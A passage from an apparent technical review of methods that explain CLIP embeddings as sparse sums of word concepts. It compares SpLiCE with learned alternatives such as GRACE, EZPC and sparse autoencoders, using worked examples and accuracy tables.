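If w is a nonnegative solution, we can add the same multiple of n₁, n₂ and so on to its weights without changing Cw, so every image has infinitely many nonnegative solutions. Before centering, all word vectors share a large common component, so the condition probably holds. Centering makes a nonnegative decomposition of images possible, but it also removes this route to uniqueness.

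Leaving out the centering would not necessarily help. Wang and colleagues note that for random Gaussian vectors, the condition almost always fails in large problems if the number of dimensions is less than half the number of columns. In SpLiCE, the number of dimensions is 3.4% of the number of columns.

The extra solutions in this argument use all 15,000 words, and the ℓ1 penalty eliminates them. SpLiCE also needs the penalty to find the right short list. In 2005, David Donoho and Jared Tanner gave the exact condition for this when the sum has no error. The condition concerns the flat-sided surface that wraps tightly around the word vectors when they are treated as points. ℓ1 minimisation recovers every nonnegative combination of two words only if the line between any two points is an edge of that surface. For combinations of k words, every set of k points must form a face.

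In the example, the line from "dog" to "grass" is not an edge because "puppy" sticks out beyond it. A vocabulary with phrases could easily contain more cases like this. If the vector for "black dog" sticks out between "black" and "dog", the decomposition of a picture whose embedding is the sum of those two word vectors will use the phrase instead. That substitution is an improvement, but "puppy" is wrong if the dog is old.

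### Reading the weights

The weights are therefore better evidence about groups of similar words than about single words. "Puppy" in a list is good evidence that the embedding points towards dogs, but weaker evidence of the animal's age. The absence of "dog" from the list is not evidence that the picture has no dog. Kamiya and colleagues caution that correlated words can replace one another in the solution, so some of the changes they saw in the top-ranked words may come from instability in the decomposition rather than from a change in the prompts. They also stress that the weights are fitted afterwards and don't measure activity inside CLIP.

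*Disentangling Superpositions* describes the same problem in models that predict brain activity from word embeddings. Different combinations of correlated semantic directions can give identical predictions, so the weights can't show which meanings a part of the brain responds to.

A simple way to check whether a specific word matters is to delete it from the vocabulary and solve again. If a near-synonym takes its place and the cosine stays about the same, the choice of word didn't matter much. Adding up the weights of similar words also helps. In the example, deleting "puppy" raises the weight of "dog" from 0 to 0.7, but the total for the two words falls only from 0.755 to 0.7.

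A word's weight can change considerably even if the word stays on the list. For the same image, the weight of "grass" rises from 0.289 to 0.5 when "puppy" is gone, because "puppy" had accounted for some of the grass. We therefore can't read the weight of "grass" as the amount of grass in the picture without looking at the other words on the list.

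## Learning the decomposition from many images

SpLiCE solves a separate problem for each image, so one image's weights do not affect another's, even when it processes them in one batch. Peirone and colleagues object that this decomposition is local, because it fits each embedding alone and ignores how the images relate to one another.

Similar images can get word lists with no words in common. In the dog example with λ = 0.1, the photograph of a dog on grass, (0.8, 0.6), gets 0.755 "puppy" and 0.289 "grass". Suppose a second photograph shows a dog and no grass, (1, 0). Its solution is 0.9 "dog". The two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but someone counting the pictures with "dog" in their lists would miss the first one. The rebuilt vectors are still similar, with a cosine of 0.82.

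Peirone and colleagues, who developed the learned method GRACE, found signs of this in videos of everyday activities. They trained classifiers to predict the type of activity, such as cooking, from the concept weights alone, with a penalty that favored using few concepts. The classifiers used 633 concepts when trained on SpLiCE's weights and about 28 when trained on GRACE's. This suggests that SpLiCE describes the same activity with different words in different videos. However, the classifiers were more accurate with SpLiCE's weights (a mean average precision of 86, compared with 73 for GRACE's), so the varying words did contain information about the activity.

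Another complaint about SpLiCE is that it is slow. Yu and colleagues measured 133 milliseconds per image for SpLiCE and 10 for their own method, which needs no solver. They attribute the difference to iterative solvers that typically run on a CPU, so the GPU version of SpLiCE would probably narrow the gap for large collections.

### Retrieving candidates from five million phrases

*Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps the separate regression for each image but makes the vocabulary much larger. Its method, Z-CBM, uses noun phrases from four collections of image captions, about 20 million before filtering and about 5 million after. Fitting weights for all of them would be impractical, so Z-CBM first finds the 2,048 phrases most similar to the image, then uses ℓ1-penalised regression to rebuild the image's embedding from those.

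The search makes rare and specific phrases available without any training. But it ranks phrases by similarity to the whole image, the same ranking that put "puppy" and "dog" ahead of "grass". For a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a set of 5 million phrases could contain thousands of near-synonyms for the dog. If these fill the list of candidates, the regression cannot select a phrase for the lawn, because it chooses only from that list.

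The printed regression formula also allows negative weights, and the default penalty is weak. Even if we read its value of 0.00001 on scikit-learn's scale, it is about 40 times weaker than λ = 0.2. Z-CBM improves coverage, but the objection to solving each image alone still applies. Two similar photographs can even have different sets of candidates, which makes their lists harder to compare.

### A surrogate built from captions

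Hoang-Xuan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model*, train a model on many images. For each image, their method, EXPLAIN-R, builds a second embedding, called a surrogate, as a weighted sum of concepts. The surrogate is meant to behave like the original embedding but need not equal it.

As Peirone and colleagues describe the method, a separate model, BLIP-2, writes ten captions for each image. The initial evidence for a concept is its relative frequency in those captions. A trained model then turns this evidence into the surrogate. During training, a softmax turns the similarities between the images and captions in each batch into probabilities. The loss measures how far the surrogate's probabilities are from the original embedding's, both for images given captions and for captions given images.

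This loss avoids a difficulty in SpLiCE's objective. Because of the modality gap, a sum of text vectors may be unable to match an image embedding, but it can still rank captions in the same order as the embedding does. However, the words no longer come from CLIP alone. If BLIP-2 generates the word "bowl", it counts as evidence even when CLIP barely encodes the bowl. The explanation also lacks words for anything that CLIP encodes but BLIP-2 omits.

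Captioning also takes a lot of compute. Peirone and colleagues used about 3,000 GPU hours to caption 3.8 million video clips. They then replaced the caption evidence with the concepts most similar to the image according to CLIP and left the rest of EXPLAIN-R unchanged. Prediction agreement rose on all seven of their benchmarks, but accuracy at matching images with captions fell on both datasets that tested it, so the captions seem to help mainly on tasks that involve captions.

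### GRACE

GRACE starts from CLIP's own similarities and replaces the solver with a trained network. CLIP's encoders stay unchanged. For an image embedding z and concept vectors c₁, c₂ and so on, the method has four steps:

1. Compute the similarity of the image to every concept, αⱼ = cos(z, cⱼ).
2. Multiply each similarity by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that a small neural network H computes from z. This gives α̃ⱼ = αⱼ H(z)ⱼ.
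3. Turn the results into weights with a softmax, wⱼ = exp(α̃ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(α̃ₖ/τ), where τ = 0.05.
4. Rebuild the embedding as z̃ = QCw, where Q is a learned orthogonal matrix.

The first step brings back the problem with near-synonyms, which the gate is meant to fix. The photograph of the dog on grass has a similarity of 0.936 to "puppy", 0.8 to "dog" and 0.6 to "grass". Without a gate, the softmax would give "puppy" 94% of the weight, "dog" 6% and "grass" 0.1%. Suppose the gate outputs 0.7 for "puppy", 0.5 for "dog" and 1 for "grass". Multiplying by these reduces the similarities to 0.655, 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights become 75%, 0.5% and 25%.

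Peirone and colleagues checked the gate by sorting the 25 strongest concepts for each ImageNet class into the 120 clusters of similar concepts they had found in the LAION vocabulary. The median class's concepts fell into 16 clusters with the gate and 9 without it, so the gate removes repetition.

The softmax makes every weight positive, which satisfies the ban on negative weights but also means that none is exactly zero. Even a fully closed gate only sets a concept's similarity to zero, which still contributes e⁰ = 1 to the softmax. GRACE's lists are therefore sparse only in the sense that a few concepts hold most of the weight. The weights also always sum to one, even when the vocabulary describes an image badly. SpLiCE's weights can shrink or vanish in that case, so the reader can see that the fit is poor.

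### What the rotation is for

GRACE's formulas do not center the vectors, so the matrix Q has to move the text vectors into the region of the image vectors. Q is orthogonal, so it can rotate the whole set of concept vectors but cannot change the angles between them. For example, "dog" and "puppy" are as close after the rotation as before it. Peirone and colleagues keep Q orthogonal with the Cayley transform, which turns any antisymmetric matrix into a rotation.

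An unrestricted linear map could fit the images better by stretching the space and changing those angles, but the vector attached to "dog" might then partly represent something else. Peirone and colleagues measured this trade-off by training GRACE with four kinds of map. The second column below gives prediction agreement on EgoMCQ, a test in which a model chooses the one of five video clips that matches a sentence. The third gives the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between GRACE's similarity scores and human ratings on ConVisBench.

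| Map applied to the concept vectors | Prediction agreement | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 53.9 |
| Rotation | 77.9% | 51.0 |
| Any linear map | 79.9% | 48.3 |
| Neural network | 80.4% | 47.9 |

The rotation produces 84% of the linear map's gain in agreement and about half of its loss in correlation. This is a sensible compromise, though the unchanged word vectors gave the weights that best matched human ratings.

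Preserving the angles between concepts also does not guarantee that each concept keeps its meaning. A rotation could in principle move "dog" to where the images of cats are, as long as every other concept moved with it, and only the training loss discourages this.

### Preserving similarities between images

GRACE does not try to make the squared distance between z̃ and z small, as SpLiCE does. With both vectors rescaled to length one, its reconstruction loss for a batch of images is

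L_rec = −Σᵢ log [exp(z̃ᵢ · zᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̃ᵢ · zₖ/τ)] + Σᵢ Σⱼ (z̃ᵢ · z̃ⱼ − zᵢ · zⱼ)².

The second part compares images in pairs. If the embeddings of two images have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their reconstructions should too. A batch of 512 images contains about 131,000 pairs.

This part alone would not be enough, because rotating all the reconstructions together would move each one away from its original without changing their similarities to one another. The first part prevents this by requiring each reconstruction to be closer to its own original than to the other originals in the batch. CLIP's training compares images and captions in the same way. A reconstruction can meet this requirement without being very close to its original, so GRACE allows for the part of an image embedding that text vectors cannot reproduce.

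Both parts apply to the rebuilt vectors rather than directly to the words. In the dog example, those vectors were already similar even though the word lists had nothing in common. Two more terms apply to the weights.

An ℓ1 penalty would be useless for making the weights sparse, because weights that are positive and sum to one always have an ℓ1 norm of one. GRACE instead assumes that the weights follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of nonnegative numbers that sum to one. Its concentration parameter ω lies between 0 and 1, and lower values make uneven lists more likely. Taking the negative logarithm of its density gives

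L_reg = (1 − ω) Σᵢ Σₖ log(wᵢₖ + ε).

The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. With two concepts and ε = 0.001, an even split contributes 2 log 0.501, or about −1.4, while a list that puts all its weight on one concept contributes about −6.9. Because training minimizes the loss, this term favors the list with all its weight on one concept. The term disappears at ω = 1.

The other term asks images of the same category to use similar words:

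L_con = Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢⱼ D(wᵢ, wⱼ).

Here δᵢⱼ is +1 if images i and j belong to the same category and −1 otherwise. D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical lists and largest for lists with no overlap. To compute it, we average the two lists and measure how far each is from the average. The full training loss is L_rec + λ_r L_reg + λ_c L_con, where the constants λ_r and λ_c set the strength of the added terms.

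The categories are ImageNet's class labels for photographs and activity labels for videos, so GRACE does use labels, though it needs none for concepts. The negative sign for different categories may also separate images that should share words. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random batch of 512 images contains only about 131 pairs from the same class. The negative sign therefore pushes apart the word lists of nearly all pairs, including those of two dog breeds that ought to share "dog" and "fur".

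When Peirone and colleagues removed the consistency term, the activity classifiers used 28.5 concepts instead of 27.8 and were almost as accurate. This suggests that the comparison with SpLiCE is reasonably fair, even though the full version of GRACE had trained on the same kind of activity labels that the classifiers were predicting. It also suggests that most of GRACE's consistency comes from the rest of the method.

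### Letting the word vectors drift

Learning can also start from word vectors. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a matrix A whose columns are the text embeddings of several thousand concepts, then adjusts the columns during training. The loss penalises their squared distance from the original embeddings, as well as differences between the class probabilities computed from the concepts and CLIP's own.

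The method, EZPC, explains a class prediction rather than rebuilding an embedding. Let aⱼ be the column for concept j, v the image embedding and t the class's text embedding. The score for the class is

(v · a₁)(t · a₁) + (v · a₂)(t · a₂) + … .

Each product is the exact contribution of one concept to the score, and decomposing a new image takes only a matrix multiplication. But the method doesn't constrain the products to be sparse or nonnegative.

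Whether the concept names still fit depends on the balance between the two parts of the loss. When Ozdemir and colleagues gave the prediction part a weight of 1, the strongest concepts were relevant to the image. At a weight of 100, accuracy was slightly higher, but unrelated concepts appeared. This can happen because the scores equal vᵀAAᵀt, and multiplying A on the right by any orthogonal matrix leaves AAᵀ unchanged. Such a multiplication can mix all the concept values without affecting the predictions. Matching CLIP's predictions therefore can't determine which column should be named "feathers", which depends on the tie to the original word vectors.

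### Learning the whole dictionary

Directions that don't have to come from words can fit the image embeddings much more closely. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) finds them with canonical correlation analysis. This technique looks for one direction in the image embeddings and one in the text embeddings such that the positions of matching image-text pairs along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A singular value decomposition computes all the pairs at once, without iterative training.

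The directions have no names at first. To name them, Gordon and colleagues average the image embeddings of each class in a labelled dataset and assign each direction to one class so that the total similarity is as high as possible. They then decompose new images with ℓ1-penalised regression on the named directions, allowing negative weights.

The resulting fit is almost exact, but rebuilding each embedding takes many directions. In the main experiment, Gordon and colleagues used 500 ImageNet classes, and accuracy was highest when about half the weights were nonzero. Each image then gets about 250 concepts, far too many to read. The matching step must also give every direction a class name, even if the best remaining name fits poorly. SCoCCA fits CLIP better than a word dictionary does, but it loses the large vocabulary, the short lists and the guarantee that the "beagle" direction is CLIP's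 own vector for that word.

A single direction may also be too little for a broad concept. An "animal" vector has no room for the difference between a dog and a horse. Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, give each concept several learned vectors, typically 5 to 20. Their nonnegative combinations form a cone, and an image embedding is approximately a sum of one component from the cone of each concept in the image:

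x ≈ B₁α₁ + B₂α₂ + … , with every αⱼ ≥ 0.

Bⱼ holds the vectors for concept j. During training, image labels determine which concepts can be active, so αⱼ is zero for an image without label j. The algorithm alternates between fitting the coefficients and updating the vectors one at a time. Li and colleagues also tried a version that uses CLIP's zero-shot predictions as labels, and another that uses no labels and keeps only the few strongest groups of vectors.

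The component for "animal" can then be used to search for pictures with a similar animal, whatever the background. SLiCC's experiments also support excluding negative weights, since allowing them with one version of CLIP lowered search performance on all five datasets. The main drawback is a smaller vocabulary. The COCO model had only 12 concepts, and the individual vectors within a cone have no names, so a reader learns that the picture contains an animal but must look at similar pictures to find out which kind.

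Yu and colleagues dispense with regression altogether. They whiten the embeddings, rescale them to length one and divide them into 500 overlapping clusters. Each cluster k has a mean direction μₖ, a concentration κₖ and an overall frequency πₖ, which an iterative procedure estimates from the data. The weight of a cluster for an image embedding u is the probability that u belongs to it:

γₖ(u) = πₖ fₖ(u) / Σⱼ πⱼ fⱼ(u), with fₖ(u) proportional to exp(κₖ μₖ · u).

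Each cluster gets up to ten keywords. One picture received 61.3% for "teddy, bear, stuffed" and 37.2% for "child, young, woman", which seems like a good description of a child with a teddy bear.

Unlike SpLiCE's weights, the 61.3% and 37.2% express uncertainty about which cluster the image comes from, because the model assumes that every image comes from exactly one. A similar photograph well inside the teddy bear cluster could get nearly 100% for teddy bears even with the child clearly visible. Yu and colleagues interpret the probabilities as amounts in a sum, but the fitting procedure doesn't make that sum match the embedding. The method is faster and produces coherent groups of words, but it can't account for the parts of a scene separately.

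### Directions that change between runs

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels or a fixed number of classes. Encoder weights turn an embedding into thousands of values, a cutoff keeps only the largest, and decoder vectors rebuild the embedding from those. Training adjusts the encoder weights and decoder vectors to reduce the reconstruction error. The Kempner Institute found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed CLIP's embeddings more accurately at a given sparsity level than other ways of learning a dictionary.

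Peirone and colleagues describe a method called DN-CBM, which names each direction with the closest label from a vocabulary. The closest label may still be far from the direction, and two directions can differ in ways that no word in the vocabulary captures.

The directions also depend on the training run. The Kempner Institute trained the same autoencoder with five random seeds and matched directions across the resulting dictionaries as closely as possible. The average similarity of matched directions was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 directions with the most weight, which carried 99% of the total. The main directions are therefore quite stable, while the other 3,500 or so vary greatly. Changing the proportion of images and texts in the training data had a similar effect. Someone looking for a rare but important pattern in a dataset may need the unstable directions.

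*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* explains that this instability arises because many pairs of dictionary and weights can reproduce the same embeddings when both are unknown. A low reconstruction error therefore does not identify the meaningful pair. The paper also argues that concept bottleneck models, which learn from human-labelled concepts, and sparse autoencoders, which learn without them, both find directions whose nonnegative combinations form a cone, but select that cone differently. It proposes checking whether a few of an autoencoder's directions can rebuild concepts that people defined in advance.

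When the dictionary is fixed, only the weights are unknown. "Dog" has the same vector in every run and for every image, so two researchers who use the same vocabulary, image mean and penalty get the same list of words for a given image. The choice between "dog" and "puppy" can still be arbitrary, but it is the same each time.

### The case for solving each image alone

Solving each image separately requires no training set. The only part of SpLiCE's decomposition fitted to data is one vector, the image mean, which is computed from COCO's photographs. SpLiCE therefore cannot learn correlations from a collection of images the way a trained network can. If most rickshaws in the training data appear in Tokyo, a network could learn to assign "tokyo" whenever it detects a rickshaw, and GRACE's consistency term would reward it for giving all rickshaws the same words.

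The word "tokyo" in GRACE's list for ImageNet's rickshaws might come from street signs in the pictures, from an association in CLIP, or from GRACE's training on ImageNet. The last explanation would not apply to SpLiCE. This difference matters most in an audit, where the user wants to discover patterns in the dataset.

There is some evidence that the risk is limited. Peirone and colleagues split ImageNet's classes into five groups with as little overlap in concepts as possible, trained GRACE without one group, and tested it on that group. It did nearly as well as a version trained on all the classes. But the training and test images came from the same dataset, so the result is only weak evidence of how well GRACE would work on X-rays or satellite images.

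The vocabulary is also easy to change with a per-image solver. We can delete "puppy", add the name of a rare disease and solve again immediately. GRACE's gate has one output for each concept, so adding a word requires retraining. One can test whether a word matters by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others, but this does not show which word would have replaced it.

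## How accuracy changes with the number of words

In SpLiCE, a larger λ gives a shorter list of words that approximates the image embedding less closely. In the dog-on-grass example, a large enough λ left only "puppy", which is enough to tell a dog from a cat, but not a dog on a lawn from a dog on a beach. How many words are needed therefore depends on the task.

Bhalla and colleagues base their recommendation of 10 to 30 words on how much people can take in, not on CLIP's requirements. Part of their evidence is how many properties people list when they describe an object. Reading a list about a whole photograph is a different task, so 30 is a rule of thumb rather than a firm limit.

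### Words compared with random directions

Bhalla and colleagues varied the number of words and measured the zero-shot accuracy of the reconstructions and their cosine similarity to the original embeddings. They used OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 and compared three kinds of dictionary, each with 15,000 vectors:

- The word dictionary contains the words and phrases from LAION captions.
- The random dictionary contains vectors drawn from a normal distribution in 512 dimensions and rescaled to length one.
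- For the learned dictionaries, an algorithm adjusted both the vectors and the weights to rebuild COCO embeddings from few vectors. One dictionary came from COCO's images and another from its captions.

The word dictionary preserved zero-shot accuracy far better than the other dictionaries, but its reconstructions were often no closer to the original embeddings than those made from random vectors.

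Among 15,000 random vectors in 512 dimensions, the 30 closest to any given image embedding have cosine similarities of about 0.13 to 0.18 with it. By a rough calculation, the best weighted sum of those 30 has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the embedding, so a similarity of 0.6 is not evidence that the vectors in a sum mean anything.

Zero-shot classification uses only the part of the embedding that makes an image more similar to one class name than to another. If this part of a centered embedding has length 0.6 and the rest, at right angles to it, has length 0.8, then a sum of words that reproduces the first part perfectly and misses the rest has a cosine of only 0.6 with the image, but ranks the classes in the same order as the full embedding. A random sum with the same cosine has errors in all directions, including those that separate zebras from horses.

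Bhalla and colleagues believe that the part of the embedding their word lists miss is non-semantic. In terms of their four conditions, this would mean that CLIP encodes some of the noise ε, such as camera angle, which a dictionary of words can't express. This would explain the result, but so would several other things. The missing part could have a meaning that class names don't test, such as the number of dogs in the image. It could lie in directions that vary only among image embeddings, which centering doesn't remove. The vocabulary could lack the right words. Near-synonyms could also make the dictionary inefficient, because 30 words clustered around a few directions cover less of the space than 30 random vectors do.

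These explanations lead to different predictions. If SpLiCE loses only noise, its reconstructions should work about as well as the original embeddings on any task about what a picture shows.

### Accuracy in the original experiments

The 2024 results mostly fit that prediction. Bhalla and colleagues used 20 to 35 words per image to measure zero-shot accuracy on four datasets, and 512 words per image on three others.

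| Dataset | Words per image | Original embedding | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 20–35 | 96% | 96% |
| SUN397 | 20–35 | 67% | 66% |
| Caltech101 | 20–35 | 90% | 86% |
| VOC2007 | 20–35 | 92% | 83% |
| ImageNet | 512 | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| MIT-States | 512 | 46.9% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR100 | 512 | 75.0% | 76.8% |

Bhalla and colleagues call the loss of accuracy at 20 to 35 words minor. That is fair for STL10, which has only ten classes, and for the scenes in SUN397. But on VOC2007 the error rate more than doubles, from 8% to 17%. SpLiCE's 83% accuracy on VOC2007 matches the figure in the original CLIP paper, but the fair comparison is with the 92% that Bhalla and colleagues measured for CLIP themselves.

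Accuracy drops only slightly on tasks with two options. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, it fell from 98% to 97% for gender and from 91% to 88% for whether the person wears glasses.

With 512 words, SpLiCE recovers all of CLIP's accuracy, so the dictionary can express what zero-shot classification needs if the list is long enough. But the embedding has 512 entries too, and a list that long is too much for a person to take in. Accuracy on CIFAR100 is higher than CLIP's, so at least 1.8% of the images must have gone from wrong to right.

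Bhalla and colleagues also trained linear classifiers (probes), but these results are hard to interpret. On CIFAR100, a probe trained on the original embeddings was 97% accurate on those embeddings and 96% accurate on reconstructions from an average of three words. Probes trained on the reconstructions were 95% accurate whether the reconstructions used 3, 6, 23 or 117 words.

These scores seem too high. The same model's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR100 is 75%, and a gain of 22 points is large, even though training on labelled images usually helps. Three words would also have to identify one of 100 classes almost perfectly. On MIT-States, the probes' accuracy is 88% at every length from 4 to 27 words, compared with a zero-shot accuracy of 47%. Bhalla and colleagues don't explain why the probes score so much higher. Whatever the reason, we can't use these scores to work out how many words are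 needed, because they hardly change with the length of the list.

### Later measurements

Two groups that later used SpLiCE as a baseline found much larger losses. Peirone and colleagues compared SpLiCE with GRACE, their learned decomposition, and with EXPLAIN-R, which builds a surrogate embedding from words in machine-written captions. All three methods used a CLIP ViT-B/32 model. The two columns for Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, show how often the correct match ranked first in a search. Agreement is the share of images for which the reconstruction and the original embedding give the same class.

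| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet agreement | Finding the caption | Finding the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.9% | – | 67.2% | 63.6% |
| SpLiCE | 42.9% | 51.3% | 36.4% | 36.8% |
| GRACE | 48.0% | 60.2% | 48.5% | 42.8% |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.8% | 50.2% | 45.7% | 49.3% |

Ozdemir and colleagues, who developed EZPC, ran SpLiCE and Z-CBM with the official code and default settings, using CLIP's ResNet-50 model. They had trained EZPC on 80% of the classes in each dataset. Each score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on those classes and accuracy on the remaining 20%, so a method must do well on both to score well.

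| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE | Z-CBM | EZPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 (scenes) | 36.2% | 28.2% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% | 40.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 69.3% | 38.9% | 58.5% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 53.0% | 30.0% | 46.2% | 48.1% |
| CUB (bird species) | 47.4% | 7.0% | 18.9% | 46.5% |

SpLiCE keeps 78% of CLIP's accuracy on scenes but only 15% on bird species.

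### Why the losses are larger

The later experiments differ from the 2024 ones in the CLIP model, the datasets and probably the number of words. No published test seems to change these one at a time, but we can narrow down the causes.

The CLIP model alone is an unlikely explanation. Bhalla and colleagues used OpenCLIP's weights, while Peirone and colleagues seem to have used OpenAI's. But Bhalla and colleagues also tried OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, with a vocabulary of 10,000 single words, and they describe the results as similar apart from much lower overall accuracy.

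Much of the accuracy loss on birds, and some of it on ImageNet, comes from the vocabulary. Few bird species have a common one- or two-word name, and Bhalla and colleagues had already found that adding ImageNet's class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably. EZPC had an advantage because GPT-3 had written its concepts for the classes in these datasets.

GRACE's vocabulary in the comparison came from captions of ImageNet pictures, but that doesn't explain its lead over SpLiCE. When Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE with the LAION vocabulary instead, its accuracy on ImageNet was 47.4% and its agreement 59.9%, almost the same as before.

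Something other than vocabulary also seems to affect how much accuracy SpLiCE loses, because the loss differed widely between two datasets of scenes, whose names are ordinary words such as "kitchen". SpLiCE lost one point of accuracy out of 67 on SUN397 in 2024 and eight points out of 36 on Places365 in the later test.

The most likely remaining cause is the length of the lists. The lists for SUN397 had 20 to 35 words, but most of the 2024 experiments used a penalty that gave only 5 to 20. Ozdemir and colleagues kept the default settings. Peirone and colleagues report about 40 words per video on two datasets, but no number for photographs. If the later lists were short, we would expect a larger loss. Z-CBM's results fit this explanation. It has a much weaker penalty and kept 87% of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, although its five million phrases must have helped as well. Reports of SpLiCE's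 accuracy should therefore include the average number of words.

### Equal accuracy with different predictions

Suppose CLIP and a reconstruction classify four photographs:

| Photograph | CLIP | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | zebra | zebra |
| Horse | horse | donkey |
| Donkey | horse | donkey |
| Camel | llama | llama |

CLIP and the reconstruction are each right about two of the four photographs, but they give the same answer for only two, the zebra and the camel. For the donkey, the reconstruction is right and CLIP is wrong, so the word list might support the answer "donkey", but it can't explain why CLIP answered "horse". Their shared mistake about the camel is more useful to someone studying CLIP, because the words may show why CLIP answered "llama".

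EZPC's score on CIFAR-100 is within half a point of CLIP's, but Ozdemir and colleagues found that the two predict the same class for only 80.3% of images. The gains and losses from the changed predictions almost cancelled out. Agreement was 92.9% on ImageNet with 100 classes and 72.4% with 1,000.

Peirone and colleagues found that EXPLAIN-R had the highest accuracy of the three decomposition methods on ImageNet but the lowest agreement. It uses evidence from a captioning model, which can recognise things that CLIP misses. When they replaced the captions with CLIP's own similarities, agreement rose from 50.2% to 67.7%, higher than GRACE's, and accuracy rose slightly to 52.5%. On Flickr30k, however, the share of photographs for which the correct caption ranked first fell from 45.7% to 37.8%.

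*Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* introduced EXPLAIN-R and reports that the method is more faithful than its baseline. Whether EXPLAIN-R also beats SpLiCE depends on its training data. When trained on ImageNet, it agreed with CLIP less often than SpLiCE on pictures of flowers (16.6% vs. 26.1%) and food (45.8% vs. 51.8%). When trained on the same dataset it was tested on, it agreed more often than SpLiCE, at 37.7% on flowers and 63.6% on food. SpLiCE was not trained on any of these datasets.

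SpLiCE's agreement of 51.3% on ImageNet means that CLIP classifies nearly half of the rebuilt embeddings differently from the originals. SpLiCE was right on only 42.9% of the images, so it gave the same wrong answer as CLIP on at least 8.4% of them. A word list is a better guide to CLIP's prediction for an image when the rebuilt embedding gets the same prediction as the original, which users can check by classifying both.

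With fewer options, agreement is higher. In EgoMCQ, where the model picks one of five video clips, it chose the same clip as with the original embeddings 70.4% of the time using SpLiCE and 77.9% using GRACE. When the five clips came from different videos, accuracy was 84.9% with the original embeddings, 79.0% with SpLiCE and 81.4% with GRACE. When they came from the same video, which is much harder, accuracy was 37.6%, 34.6% and 35.4%, respectively. SpLiCE needed about 42 words per video, so these results don't show how accurate a list of 10 words would be.

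### What short lists lose

The Flickr30k searches suggest that SpLiCE discards more than non-semantic noise. Captions describe what photographs show, and SpLiCE put the right caption first little more than half as often as CLIP did, so much of the missing information must be the kind people put in captions. Part of the drop comes from near misses, since a small error can move the right caption from first place to third. But the right caption was missing from the top ten for 25% of the photographs, compared with 6% for the original embeddings.

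Short word lists probably hurt search more than classification because a caption contains more details than a class name. "Puppy" is enough to choose the class "dog", but a large collection has many photographs of dogs, so a search may also need "lawn" to find the right one.

Bhalla and colleagues ran similar searches on sets of 1,024 COCO images. With short lists, the word dictionary did better than the random and learned ones, even though the learned ones were fitted to COCO. Beyond 30 words, the dictionary learned from images was slightly better at finding a photograph from its caption. Words are therefore a good dictionary for this task when the list is short enough to read, though they are much less accurate than the full embedding.

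Li and colleagues tested image-to-image search. They ranked the images in a collection by their similarity to a query image and checked which of the top 20 showed the same kind of thing as the query. The scores below are mean average precision, which is 1 when all 20 are relevant.

| Dataset | Original embedding | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| VOC2012 | 0.848 | 0.800 |
| COCO | 0.791 | 0.737 |
| MIRFlickr25K | 0.728 | 0.669 |
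| CIFAR-100, two or three pictures per image | 0.533 | 0.442 |
| Double MNIST, two handwritten digits per image | 0.688 | 0.356 |

The loss is moderate on photographs. On VOC2012, there was no loss (0.770 compared with 0.769) when the results had to show the same kind of object, such as a dog rather than any animal. On handwritten digits, SpLiCE scores about half as high as the original embeddings. The digit is part of the picture's meaning, and the original embeddings encode it fairly well, so SpLiCE loses meaningful information here.

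SpLiCE also loses some non-semantic content. Dhimoïla and colleagues found an image-only feature for badly cropped pictures, which fits Bhalla and colleagues' explanation, but they also found one for logos, which have a meaning. The modality gap and the loss of non-semantic content are therefore overlapping explanations. Neither accounts for the digits unless CLIP places images of a seven far from the word "seven", which is possible, but Li and colleagues didn't test it.

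Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, argue that a fixed vocabulary is to blame. They assume that every embedding is an exact sum of k true concepts. Let C* be the matrix of those concepts and Z* the matrix of how much of each concept each image contains. If the best combinations of dictionary words still miss C* by at least δ, then the total reconstruction error over the dataset is at least

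σₖ(Z*) δ,

where σₖ(Z*) is the smallest singular value of Z*. This value is small when some concept is rare or nearly always occurs with others.

The theorem is correct but probably doesn't apply to SpLiCE. It allows any number of words with weights of any sign, and 15,000 word vectors almost certainly span all 512 dimensions. If they do, each true concept is exactly reproduced by some combination of words, so δ and the bound are both zero. Accuracy recovers fully at 512 words, which also suggests that the dictionary covers every direction that matters for classification. A missing word lowers accuracy when the list is short, because it takes several other words to replace it.

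### Better fits with other directions

Zhao and colleagues approximate the original embeddings more closely by learning directions from the images. They use a singular value decomposition to find the k directions that capture the most variation, then rotate them with a method called Varimax so that each image depends strongly on a few directions and weakly on the rest. On ImageNet, the cosine similarity to the original embeddings rose with k and was substantially higher than SpLiCE's at "comparable numbers of concepts".

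The comparison favours Zhao and colleagues' method. With k = 50, all images share the same 50 directions, and each image's reconstruction can use all of them, with weights of either sign. With 50 words, SpLiCE chooses 50 for each image from a vocabulary of 15,000. Zhao and colleagues also seem to have learned the directions from the same ImageNet images they rebuilt. A singular value decomposition gives the smallest possible squared error for k shared directions, so we would expect a close fit.

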